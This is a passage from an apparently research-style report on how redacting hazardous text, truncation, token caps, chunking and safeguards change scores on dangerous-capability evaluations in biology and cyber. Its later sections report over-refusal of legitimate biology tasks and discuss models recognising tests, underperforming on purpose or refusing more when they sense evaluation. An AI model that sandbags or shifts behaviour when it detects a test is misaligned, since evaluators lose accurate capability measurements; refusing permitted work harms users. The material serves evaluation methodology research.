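O'Brien and colleagues' first remedy was to drop the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly from the answer choices alone, and keep the other 868, which they call the robust subset. This works fairly well, as the same models score 33.5%, 28.7% and 26.8% on the remaining questions without seeing the question text, close to chance. A model that wasn't used to select the questions might guess somewhat better.

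Filtering removes about a third of the test, including some questions that measured real knowledge. About 20 of the 405 questions would have been removed even if all three models had guessed blindly. The remaining subset is probably harder than the full set because it leaves out questions that models find easy, so an evaluator can't keep a threshold chosen for all 1,273.

The second remedy is the cloze format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator gives it the question followed by one option and records the probability it assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word, in that option. After doing this for all four, the evaluator counts the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's answer:

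(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

Dividing by n, the number of tokens, matters because every extra token lowers the total probability. An option of two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each has a total of 0.04, while one of four tokens with 0.3 each has only 0.0081. Without the correction, the shorter option would score higher, even though the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the longer one.

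The cloze format excludes 197 questions that make no sense unless all the options are visible, such as those that ask which of several things is worst or include an option like "Both A and C". The filtered models score at about chance on the remaining 1,076, even though the one in the table gets 33.87% on the robust multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by disturbing the models' internal processing in ways they had tuned on 32 other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze ones. They speculate that the attack had brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

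But the cloze format may underestimate a model, because the model can't reason before answering and may assign a low probability to a correct option that is oddly phrased. A low cloze score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if attackers would ask it to think a problem through. Many commercial services also don't give outsiders the probabilities needed for scoring.

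Open-answer questions and agent tasks don't list options, but a model can still guess correctly if there are few possible answers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates this risk from 0 to 3. A task that requires working code gets 0, because a random program almost never works. A task gets 2 if guessing would succeed at least 10% of the time, and 3 if the transcript also shows that the model guessed the answer.

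### Redacting the options

So far the options have been intact, but in a hazardous item the correct option may be the most dangerous text. Suppose the yeast question had asked which water temperature killed the yeast, with the options 10 °C, 20 °C, 30 °C and 80 °C. Masking only 80 °C would show which option is correct, and masking all four would make the question unanswerable. Replacing the numbers with "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" would keep it answerable but make it much easier.

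New wording can also create a second correct answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the popular general benchmark MMLU, includes distractors written by a language model. Balepur and colleagues checked the items with language models, which flagged 22% as having a distractor that was actually correct, up from 10% in the original MMLU. In one item, the right answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change". When the same team asked three models to repair flawed TruthfulQA items, the rewriting introduced new errors in 56% to 68% of them. These questions are harmless, but an evaluator who has a model write substitutes for dangerous options should expect similar mistakes.

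Test designers can remove a dangerous answer completely by replacing it with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct option. A model can no longer succeed by recognising the answer and has to reject all the other options. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used this substitution on 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, after removing items that would not work with the change. The researchers wanted to separate reasoning from memorisation, so their study is evidence about redaction only by analogy, but they ran the same items with and without the edit.

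Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. The table gives four results on the English version of MMLU.

| Model | Original items | Correct option replaced | Edit effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | −24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | −46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | −12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | −57 |

DeepSeek trailed Claude by 14 points on the original items and led it by 20 on the edited ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models whose scores fell most had relied most on memory. Consistent with this, scores fell less on average on the private questions, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

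But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 scored 9%, far below the 25% it would have got by guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to avoid "none of the others" because it is common in exams but seldom correct. The edited question is also harder, since a person can know the right answer without being able to refute every wrong one. An evaluator who used this edit to keep a dangerous answer out of a test could therefore get a very low score from a model that knew the answer. The models tested are old, and the newer ones' scores generally fell less, so the effect may be smaller today.

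### Putting the missing text back

A model may also keep its score by working out what the evaluator removed, as it could with the yeast notes. The amount of text removed is a poor guide to how hard this will be. In *Structural Persistence Despite Sequence Redaction*, researchers masked up to 85% of a protein's sequence, and ESM3, a protein model, could still generate sequences that folded into nearly the same shape. That figure doesn't carry over to language models, because ESM3 was not reading prose or answering questions, but the remaining 15% was clearly informative. The new sequences didn't have to match the original letter for letter. Similarly, a language model doesn't need the exact number in the yeast notes, only the idea that the water was too hot.

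If the intact item is public, the model may remember it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can retrieve a phrase from its training data to answer a knowledge question that a person who had never met the term could not work out. On MMLU, ten models averaged 85% on questions that Balepur and colleagues found online and 75% on the others, although several other benchmarks showed little difference or the reverse. WMDP's questions have been public since 2024. Redacting them now would not hide the originals from a model that had trained on them, and a high score might show only that the model had seen them before.

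The model may instead fill the gap from its knowledge of the subject. A high score on the redacted item is then stronger evidence of danger than the same score on the intact item, because the model has supplied the hazardous information itself. By contrast, the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could use a biology abstract but scored near chance without it, so redacting the abstract would remove information they needed.

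## Placeholders, length, truncation and chunking

Redacting a biology abstract removes information and changes the form of the item. The prompt gets shorter or gains a string of brackets, and the question moves closer to the remaining text. A length limit, or a harness that sends the item in parts, also changes the form, sometimes without removing any hazardous text. Any of these changes can change a score. Most experiments that isolate them used harmless material and small or old models, so they apply to hazardous items only by analogy. However, evaluators have varied the limit on how long an agent may work in real tests of cyberattack capability.

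### Does length matter by itself?

An evaluator who removes a passage can replace it with a short placeholder, close the gap, or fill the space with harmless text of the same length. For "80 °C" in the yeast notes, the choice changes the length by a few tokens at most. But in an agent task with long protocols and log files, a redaction can remove thousands of tokens, so the evaluator needs to know how a change in length affects the score.

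Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the effect of length by putting irrelevant text between the evidence needed to solve a short problem and the question. In a separate check of whether the model could still find the relevant text, it had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did this correctly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

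The filler in that test came from published essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with spaces. Llama and Mistral 7B, the other small open model they tested, still lost at least 7% with 30,000 spaces. They then masked the filler. Language models use attention to weigh earlier tokens when producing the next one, and masking sets the weight of chosen tokens to zero. By contrast, a model reads a printed placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" like any other word. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's MMLU score fell from 62.8% to 41.7% and Mistral's from 53.8% to 42.0%. Since the models could now use only the evidence and the question, Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers performance.

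Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes that conclusion. Liu hid a sentence giving "the secret code of the river" in a long text and asked for the code. The rest of the text was neutral filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with 0.96 to 0.99 accuracy. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.54. Neither length nor distraction can explain the drop, because both prompts were the same length and the masked one contained less to distract the model.

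Liu attributes it to a gap in the numbering of tokens. A model tracks word order by giving each token a position number, and masked tokens keep theirs. The model may therefore get a sentence at position 500 and a question at position 32,000 with only masked tokens in between, a pattern that was absent from its training. Masking removes the distraction but adds this gap, which is a confound. Measuring the effect of length requires comparing a short prompt with a long one that has unmasked filler.

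That answers the question for finding a fact in a text, at least in small models, but not for reasoning. When Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other small models, they lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. The comparison with visible filler covers only the small Qwen model and stops at 4,096 tokens. At that length, the model scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with spaces, compared with 59.1% with no filler. Spaces did not cause a similar drop at 2,048 tokens. An evaluator who wants to keep an item's length the same should probably replace the removed text with neutral sentences instead of spaces, although the evidence for this comes from one small model.

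Larger models seem less affected. Du and colleagues tested three commercial models of the time on the version with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 did better on school mathematics than without them. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 of its 82.2 points on MMLU, but the results list identical figures for Claude on two unrelated tasks. This is probably a mistake, so the Claude figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

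Redaction shortens items more often than it lengthens them, and this might raise scores. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the evidence and then solve the problem from the copy alone. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, its accuracy was 66.7% with this method and 35.5% when it answered directly. Cutting pages of unneeded protocol from a hazardous item could help a weak model in the same way. The edit effect would then be positive for reasons unrelated to biology, so evaluators need placebo redaction, the removal of an equal amount of harmless text.

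### Filler that contradicts the evidence

The content of the added text can matter much more than its length. Liu also filled the space with sentences in the same form as the evidence, giving codes for various nouns. Codes for other nouns did little harm, and nearly all of the loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models had accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00 without such a sentence and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one.

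The arithmetic of attention helps to explain the difference. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the attention score of the evidence and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence contributes 100 to the sum. A thousand dull tokens that contribute 0.02 each add only 20, so the evidence keeps 100/120, or 83%, of the attention. Two near-copies that contribute 100 each leave it with 33%. In the small Qwen model, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 35%, and then it rose steeply. Liu measured attention without manipulating it, so this link is a correlation.

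Part of the loss has a simpler cause. If a text contains two codes for the river and no hint of which is right, even a perfect reader can only guess, and will be right half the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well models read, but it does illustrate a risk of substitution. If an evaluator changes 80 °C to 40 °C in the yeast notes but overlooks the original figure in an attached lab log, the item now has two temperatures for one flask. Leftovers like this are easy to miss in an agent task with dozens of files, and any of them could make the item unanswerable. A placeholder avoids the problem because it doesn't introduce a false value.

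Irrelevant text can also worsen performance without contradicting anything. Liu reports that Shi and colleagues showed a single irrelevant sentence is enough to worsen reasoning in a short prompt, and Gao and colleagues found that closely competing material makes accuracy collapse within the first 10% of the context. Hong and colleagues saw performance decline on long inputs across 18 frontier models, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to small models. But they changed length and content together, so their results can't show which caused the decline.

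### Where a harness cuts text

A harness can cut text from the model's input, a tool's output, the model's answer, or the transcript a grader reads. Some of these cuts may come from the software's default settings.

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, which the prompt and the answer share. When asked to shorten a prompt, vLLM, a program for running open models, keeps only the last tokens, according to a forum answer, *Does vLLM support token truncation?* A setting in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, removes the leftmost tokens by default when a prompt exceeds 2,048 tokens. A test harness built on such software may inherit its behavior. In the yeast item, cutting from the left removes the boiling water and the 80 °C first, and leaves the question and all four options. The model can still pick a letter, so a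 reader can't tell from the results that it never saw half of the notes.

Reserving room for a long answer can do the same damage. If the window holds 32,000 tokens and the harness reserves 30,000 for the answer, only 2,000 are left for the item. *Fix vLLM crash when max_gen_toks exceeds model context window* (Ali-Elganzory, 2026), a proposed repair to an evaluation harness, reported that vLLM had cut prompts to nothing to make room for the answer. The empty prompts caused a crash, which exposed the problem. If the prompts had only been cut in half, the run might have finished and produced a score.

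Agents can also fill the window with their own history. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Meridian Labs develop *Inspect*, an open-source harness for running evaluations. According to the reference page *inspect ai.agent*, its standard agent doesn't drop old messages unless the evaluator turns that option on. The evaluator can instead choose compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. AISI sets automatic compaction to start when the conversation fills 90% of the window. The summary may leave out a detail the agent needs later, such as a password it found in the first hour, and the agent then has to find it again.

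Software for agents often caps tool output too, since one command can print more than a model can usefully read. Vercel, a software company, uses a cap of 5,000 characters in a tutorial and keeps the end of the output. Pydantic's *tool output limits* describes one option that stores the full output for the model to search, and another that cuts it, keeps no copy and tells the model to run the tool again. Both documents are about general-purpose agents, and neither reports how caps affect scores. But a cap could matter in a security test. If a network scan lists the one vulnerable machine at the top, a cap that keeps the end will remove it. A capable agent may notice the cut and run a narrower scan, using some extra tokens, while a weaker one may conclude that no machine is vulnerable.

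Limits on the answer are the easiest to misread as lack of ability. In an example in AISI's *setting limits*, the harness stops an agent after 30 messages and scores whatever output exists at that point, presumably as incorrect. An agent that was one step from success gets the same score as one that was hopelessly lost. (A safety filter can also halt an answer, but a longer limit won't fix that.)

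Stopping a model early occasionally improves its score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit several answers to each task and credited the best one. Crediting the last answer instead lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

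A human or a model may grade a run from its transcript, and a long transcript may have to be shortened first. The score will be too low if the cut removes proof that the agent completed a dangerous step, and too high if it removes evidence that the agent found the solution online. Measuring this effect would require grading the same runs from both whole and shortened transcripts. Tests with an automatic check largely avoid the problem, since a program that looks for a hidden password doesn't depend on the transcript. Damaged records can also mislead later analysis. AISI lists a fix in Inspect's release notes that makes the software report an error for truncated logs that it previously read as empty.

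### Token budgets in tests of cyberattack

The best evidence on truncation comes from varying the total number of tokens an agent may use before the harness stops it. This evidence is direct because the tasks test a hazardous capability and only the cap changes. However, it concerns cutting off the model's work, not removing dangerous text from an item.

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a security company, published results from their private cyber tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens for AISI and 1,000 turns for Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results, because many models got stuck early and stayed stuck. A cap that barely affected an older model's score can therefore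 lower a newer model's score considerably.

Evaluators can work out the effect of a cap without running the test again. If an agent finds the answer after 12 million tokens, the run counts as a success under any cap above that and a failure under any cap below it. McFadyen and colleagues drew curves of this kind for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string. To see whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out, they compared its score at the cap with its score at half the cap:

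g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend held, and anything below 1 counted as a plateau. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 60.6% at 50 million has g = 0.6/0.301, or about 2, so it is still improving. By this measure, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The threshold is low, but the result means that even the highest cap gave only a lower bound on what these models could do.

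AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. Suppose each doubling adds 3 points and a model scores 50% with 2.5 million tokens. Raising the budget to 50 million is a little over four doublings, so the model would score about 63%. An evaluator who clears models scoring below 60% would therefore clear this one if the budget were capped at 2.5 million tokens, but not if it were capped at 50 million.

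The token cap also changes estimates of how difficult a task a model can handle. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. On cyber tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon of the most advanced models at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the previous year, progress also looked about 60% faster with the larger cap.

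A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a human would need. The longest tasks may well matter most in a test of dangerous capabilities. *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

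There are still good reasons to keep a low cap. AISI has used a constant limit of 2.5 million tokens for its published series of time horizons so that models can be compared. Without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Even with it, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite. But the capped results don't show what an attacker could achieve with more tokens. A 50-million-token run cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which few attackers would find prohibitive.

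More tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference to an anonymous "Model E" on Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag tasks, probably because the model used its tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower budgets to finished runs and found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but spending more money did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive task that involved investigating an attack.

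These results may not carry over to biology and chemistry. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points by raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, they gained 11.9 points by raising it from 64,000 to 5 million. The gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 without it. An agent attacking a computer usually gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked, but a model planning a laboratory experiment gets none until somebody does the experiment, so it may benefit less from a large budget.

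A token cap can also make a redaction seem to reduce an agent's performance more than it does. Suppose an agent needs 4 million tokens to solve the intact item and another 3 million to work out what the evaluator removed. Under a 5-million cap, it solves the intact version but fails the edited one, and the evaluator concludes that it can't solve the item without the missing information. Under a 10-million cap, it solves both. A fair comparison requires giving both versions the same budget, but that doesn't prevent this error. The measured effect of the edit depends on the budget, and an evaluator who uses a single low cap may mistake an agent that needs more tokens for one that can't solve the item.

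### Delivering an item in pieces

Chunking keeps every word, so any loss in performance must come from how the model receives them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and divided each into several short pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs when some keep melting. The first piece was only the question of how long it would take before he was ready, and later pieces added how fast he works, how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could reply in any way, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or no pieces were left.

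Researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving mathematics problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces rather than all at once. The average loss was 39% of the original score, although a summary figure in the same paper gives 35%. The material was harmless, so these results are evidence by analogy for tests of dangerous capabilities.

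A drop like that could have two causes. Rewriting an instruction as short pieces may lose some of its meaning, or the model may have everything it needs and handle it badly because it arrives bit by bit. To separate the two, Laban and Hayashi added a condition called CONCAT, in which the model gets all the pieces at once, as a list in a single prompt. The wording is that of the pieces, but the delivery is that of the original. The total effect then splits into two parts:

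(pieces over several turns − original) = (CONCAT − original) + (pieces over several turns − CONCAT)

The first part on the right measures the effect of the rewriting, and the second measures the effect of the piecemeal delivery. On average, models kept 95.1% of their original score under CONCAT, so most of the 39% loss came from the delivery. The table applies the same subtraction to four of the individual results.

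| Model and task | Original | CONCAT | Over several turns | Change from rewriting (points) | Change from delivery (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 | +0.3 | −61.8 |
| GPT-4.1, databases | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | −6.5 | −40.5 |
| o3, mathematics | 81.6 | 80.0 | 63.1 | −1.6 | −16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, databases | 64.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 | −16.4 | −21.8 |

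The last row shows why the control is worth running every time. For this small model, almost half of the loss came from rewriting that barely affected the stronger ones. The control isn't perfect, because CONCAT doesn't include the simulated user's further rephrasing of the pieces during the conversation. But Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them.

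Models tended to answer too early, guessing at missing details, and then to build on their own wrong answers when the real details arrived. Splitting an instruction into just two parts caused problems for the two models that Laban and Hayashi tested this way. Repeating all the pieces in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instructions, 59.1% when they came in pieces, and 76.6% when a final message repeated the pieces. Its earlier mistakes were still in the conversation when it read that final message. It scored 90.9% when given the same pieces in a fresh prompt.

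Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that chunking made the models less reliable more than it made them less capable. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. This matters more for dangerous tasks than for harmless ones, because an attacker can start again after a bad conversation or paste all the pieces into one prompt. An average score from a chunked test will therefore understate what that attacker could get.

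All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the loss may be smaller now. AISI's cyber runs show that newer agents can succeed while gathering information bit by bit over tens of millions of tokens. This is only weak evidence that the loss has disappeared, because those agents know the whole task from the start and fetch the details themselves, whereas the models in the sharded conversations didn't know what was still to come.

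Sending the parts in separate sessions gives the model a harder problem than the one Laban and Hayashi studied, because their models had all the pieces in context by the last turn. CONCAT is still useful because it tests whether the model can solve the item when given the same pieces together.

Chunking can also make a test easier. To divide a long task into parts, the evaluator has to identify the steps and put them in order, and for some attacks that planning is most of the difficulty. A model that completes every step separately may have been unable to work out the steps itself. CONCAT would not reveal this, because a list of the pieces also contains the plan. Evaluators can measure how much their planning helped the model only by including the intact version, which leaves the planning to the model.

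## Refusals, filters and signs that the prompt is a test

Redaction can also change whether the model attempts an item. Developers train most commercial models to decline requests that look dangerous, and many run a separate filter that screens prompts and answers. If an item about a pathogen sets off either safeguard, the model earns no credit even if it knows the answer. Removing the alarming words can then raise its score without changing its ability.

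Let f be the share of items that the model or the filter refuses, and a the share of attempted items that the model gets right. If refusals count as failures, the score is

(1 − f) × a

A model with a = 60% that refuses 40% of the intact items scores 36%. If it refuses only 5% of the redacted items, it scores 57%, an edit effect of +21 points. This report has so far used the intact version as the baseline, but here that version gives the worse estimate of ability because the model refuses many items it could have answered correctly.

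The same gain can hide damage to the items. If the redaction also removes something needed to solve them, and a falls to 45%, the model still scores about 43%, 7 points more than on the intact items. An evaluator who compared only the two totals would think the edit had made the items slightly easier, when the model had become a quarter less likely to solve an item it tried.

### Blocked by a filter or declined by the model

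*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of refusal on 107 biology tasks for agents. Of these, 61 are "Routine" tasks adapted from published research. One asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 are "Red-Team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a concealed hazard, such as a plain request to produce a protein that can be recognized as a toxin only from the attached file.

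Across 16 pairings of a model with a harness, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every pairing refused the Routine tasks more often, although they were legitimate work. Most refusals came from filters at the API, through which outside software sends requests to a commercial model. For GPT-5.5, these filters blocked 40% of the Routine tasks, and the agent refused only 4% after it had started to reason. The 4% figure doesn't show how the model would behave without the filters, because it never reasoned about the tasks they blocked.

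In another version of the test, the agent had to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. With one harness, the filter again blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's Routine tasks, but the model itself now rejected 20%. Changing the framing can apparently change how often a model rejects tasks without changing how often the filter blocks them, so editing the material might also affect the two safeguards differently.

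Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to surface wording, since the Routine tasks are full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". They point out that the pairings with high refusal rates on one set also had high rates on the other (r = 0.91). This is weak support, because the same correlation would appear if some providers were stricter than others about biology in general. The two sets also contain different tasks rather than two wordings of the same tasks, and nobody reran a task with its flagged words removed. The study is direct evidence that safeguards can lower scores on biological tasks, but only suggestive evidence of how much redaction would raise them.

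A second benchmark fits the keyword explanation less well. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 questions written by experts, 144 of them harmless. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless questions. Those that cautious models wrongly refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, which SecureBio takes as a sign of poor judgement at the boundary rather than blanket refusal. The two findings may be compatible, because many of the Routine tasks probably lie near that boundary too. But they lead to different predictions about redaction. Masking the name of a virus might change the refusal rate a lot if a filter reacts to single words, but if the filter reacts to the subject, it may block the redacted item almost as often as the intact one.

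### How to score a refusal

An evaluator can count a refusal as a failure, leave it out of the calculation, or report it separately. This choice can change which model ranks first. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues asked agents to work out from published experimental data what viruses, bacteria and toxins do. They ran 22 model-harness pairings three times on each of 111 tasks and used programs to grade the answers.

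Their main measure, the endpoint pass rate, is the share of attempted runs that are correct. They chose it because a model can't demonstrate an ability on a task it never tries, and because refusing is sometimes the right response to dual-use work. Anthropic's Opus 5 led on this measure with 50.3%. The overall pass rate counts refusals as failures, and on that measure xAI's Grok 4.6 led with 44.1%, while Opus 5 had 42.3%. The table gives four of the pairings. Its last column gives a range calculated from the published figures. The lower end assumes that the model would have failed every run it refused, and the upper end assumes that it would have passed them all.

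| Model and harness | Endpoint pass rate | Overall pass rate | Refused | Possible range without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 50% | 42% | 17% | 42–59% |
| Opus 4.8, PI | 45% | 31% | 31% | 31–62% |
| Grok 4.6, Grok Build | 44% | 44% | 1% | 44–45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, PI | 38% | 25% | 35% | 25–60% |

These ranges overlap too much to show which of the four models is the most capable. But with a threshold of 60%, like the one in the example from McCaslin and colleagues, Opus 5 would fall short even with full credit for every refusal. Opus 4.8 might be on either side.

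Counting refusals as failures measures how much help someone would get from the service as it stands. It is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous capability, because a model that can answer but refuses scores the same as one that can't answer. Excluding refusals can also mislead, because the remaining tasks may be unusually easy or hard, and they differ from one model to the next. On questions about how easily a pathogen spreads, Opus 4.8 had an endpoint pass rate of 100% with the PI harness and 58% with Claude Code when refusals were excluded. Wang and colleagues explain that under PI the model refused tasks that it attempted and failed under Claude Code. It was not more capable under PI, and with refusals counted as failures, the rates were 38% with PI and 36% with Claude Code.

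Refusals also seem to be more common in some subjects than in others. Counting them as failures lowered the average pass rate on those questions from 64.9% to 38.1%, but the rate on questions about virulence and toxicity fell only from 27.9% to 24.8%. The safeguards therefore probably blocked a large share of the tasks that agents do best. If an evaluator excluded refusals and then redacted the items so that the model attempted more of them, the score could change merely because the mix of attempted items had changed.

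Reporting refusals as a separate category avoids these problems, as long as the evaluator can recognise them. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the hard capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench, while the three other models each solved 12.5%. Sometimes gpt-oss-120b gave general advice about a task instead of carrying out the steps. Meta calls such responses possible "soft refusals" and says they may have contributed to the zero. A program that looks only for the hidden string records both soft refusals and answers cut off by a token limit as ordinary failures. The zero is weak evidence of anything here, since 12.5% appears to be one task out of eight.

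### Testing without the safeguards

A developer can remove much of this uncertainty by turning off the filter and testing a version of the model trained not to refuse. This test estimates what the model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody stole a copy. It also makes the edit effect easier to interpret, because fewer refusals can no longer explain a difference in results between intact and redacted items. The extra training might change the model's abilities as well as how often it refuses, so the developer should check that the original and retrained versions do equally well on harmless tasks.

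Meta didn't test a version of its Code World Model retrained to undo its safety training, and acknowledges that a fuller evaluation would include one. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful for a model anyone can download, since one expert could retrain it and pass it on to people who aren't experts.

Outside evaluators can often test only the public service, with its safeguards on. A high score still shows that the model has the ability, because it solved hazardous tasks despite the safeguards. A low score with hardly any refusals is some evidence that the ability is missing. If refusals are common, a low score shows only that the service gave little help with those items at the time of the test.

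When a test is run matters because providers can change a filter without releasing a new model. Over about three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rise by almost 30% after Google introduced blocks at the API. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 came to refuse fewer, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. If an evaluator runs the intact items in spring and the redacted ones in summer, a difference that seems to come from the redaction may come from a new filter. Alternating the two versions within a single run largely prevents this. The harness also has to stay the same. In BioSecBench-Function, Opus 5 refused 17% of runs with the Claude Code harness and 9% with Mini-SWE-Agent.

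### Do redaction marks reveal a test?

Few people who want help with an experiment would send a protocol with "[REDACTED]" in the middle, so a model might recognise from the mark that the prompt is a test. It might then refuse more often, which would offset some of the gain from removing the alarming words. It might also answer badly on purpose, though *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models rarely appear to game evaluations.

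No study found so far isolates the effect of redaction marks, so all the evidence is by analogy, and most of it concerns much plainer signals. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same requests with and without a notice that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation. The notice raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. The same information given as a machine-style configuration tag raised them by 9.0 and 3.0 points. A redaction mark looks more like the tag than the notice, but unlike the tag, it contains no explicit statement that the conversation is a test.

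Even an explicit notice that a response will be assessed may change a model's behaviour for reasons that have little to do with recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that telling 35 open models that a grader would assess the response lowered their average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, while telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. If recognising a test caused the drop, the two messages should have had opposite effects. Models may instead comply less whenever a prompt stresses that the answer matters.

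How often a model refuses also seems to depend on the kind of test it thinks it is taking. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted thousands of Qwen3-32B's responses to 55 harmful requests by what the model wrote in its reasoning. It refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it thought it was taking a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought it was taking a test of its safety. These are correlations in one model, on requests chosen because they made it mention tests unusually often. They suggest that a redaction mark would cause fewer refusals if it made an item look like a test of ability than if it made the item look like a test of safety.

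A model can react to a prompt's format without recognising that the prompt is a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B by writing both test questions and ordinary requests in benchmark format and in casual wording. The study used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark-format test questions and casual requests, labelled 94.5% of the ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests and none of the casually worded test questions, because it had learned to detect the format. A probe trained on all four kinds of prompt labelled 7.2% of those ordinary requests and 100% of those test questions as tests, so the model's activity did contain some information about a prompt's purpose.

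Nayan and colleagues used the same four groups to check how well 32 open models could pick out the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.622. The best score had been 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, where format and purpose go together. Much of these models' apparent recognition of tests is therefore sensitivity to format. A bracketed placeholder also changes the format, so if it altered a model's behaviour, that would not by itself show that the model had recognised a test.

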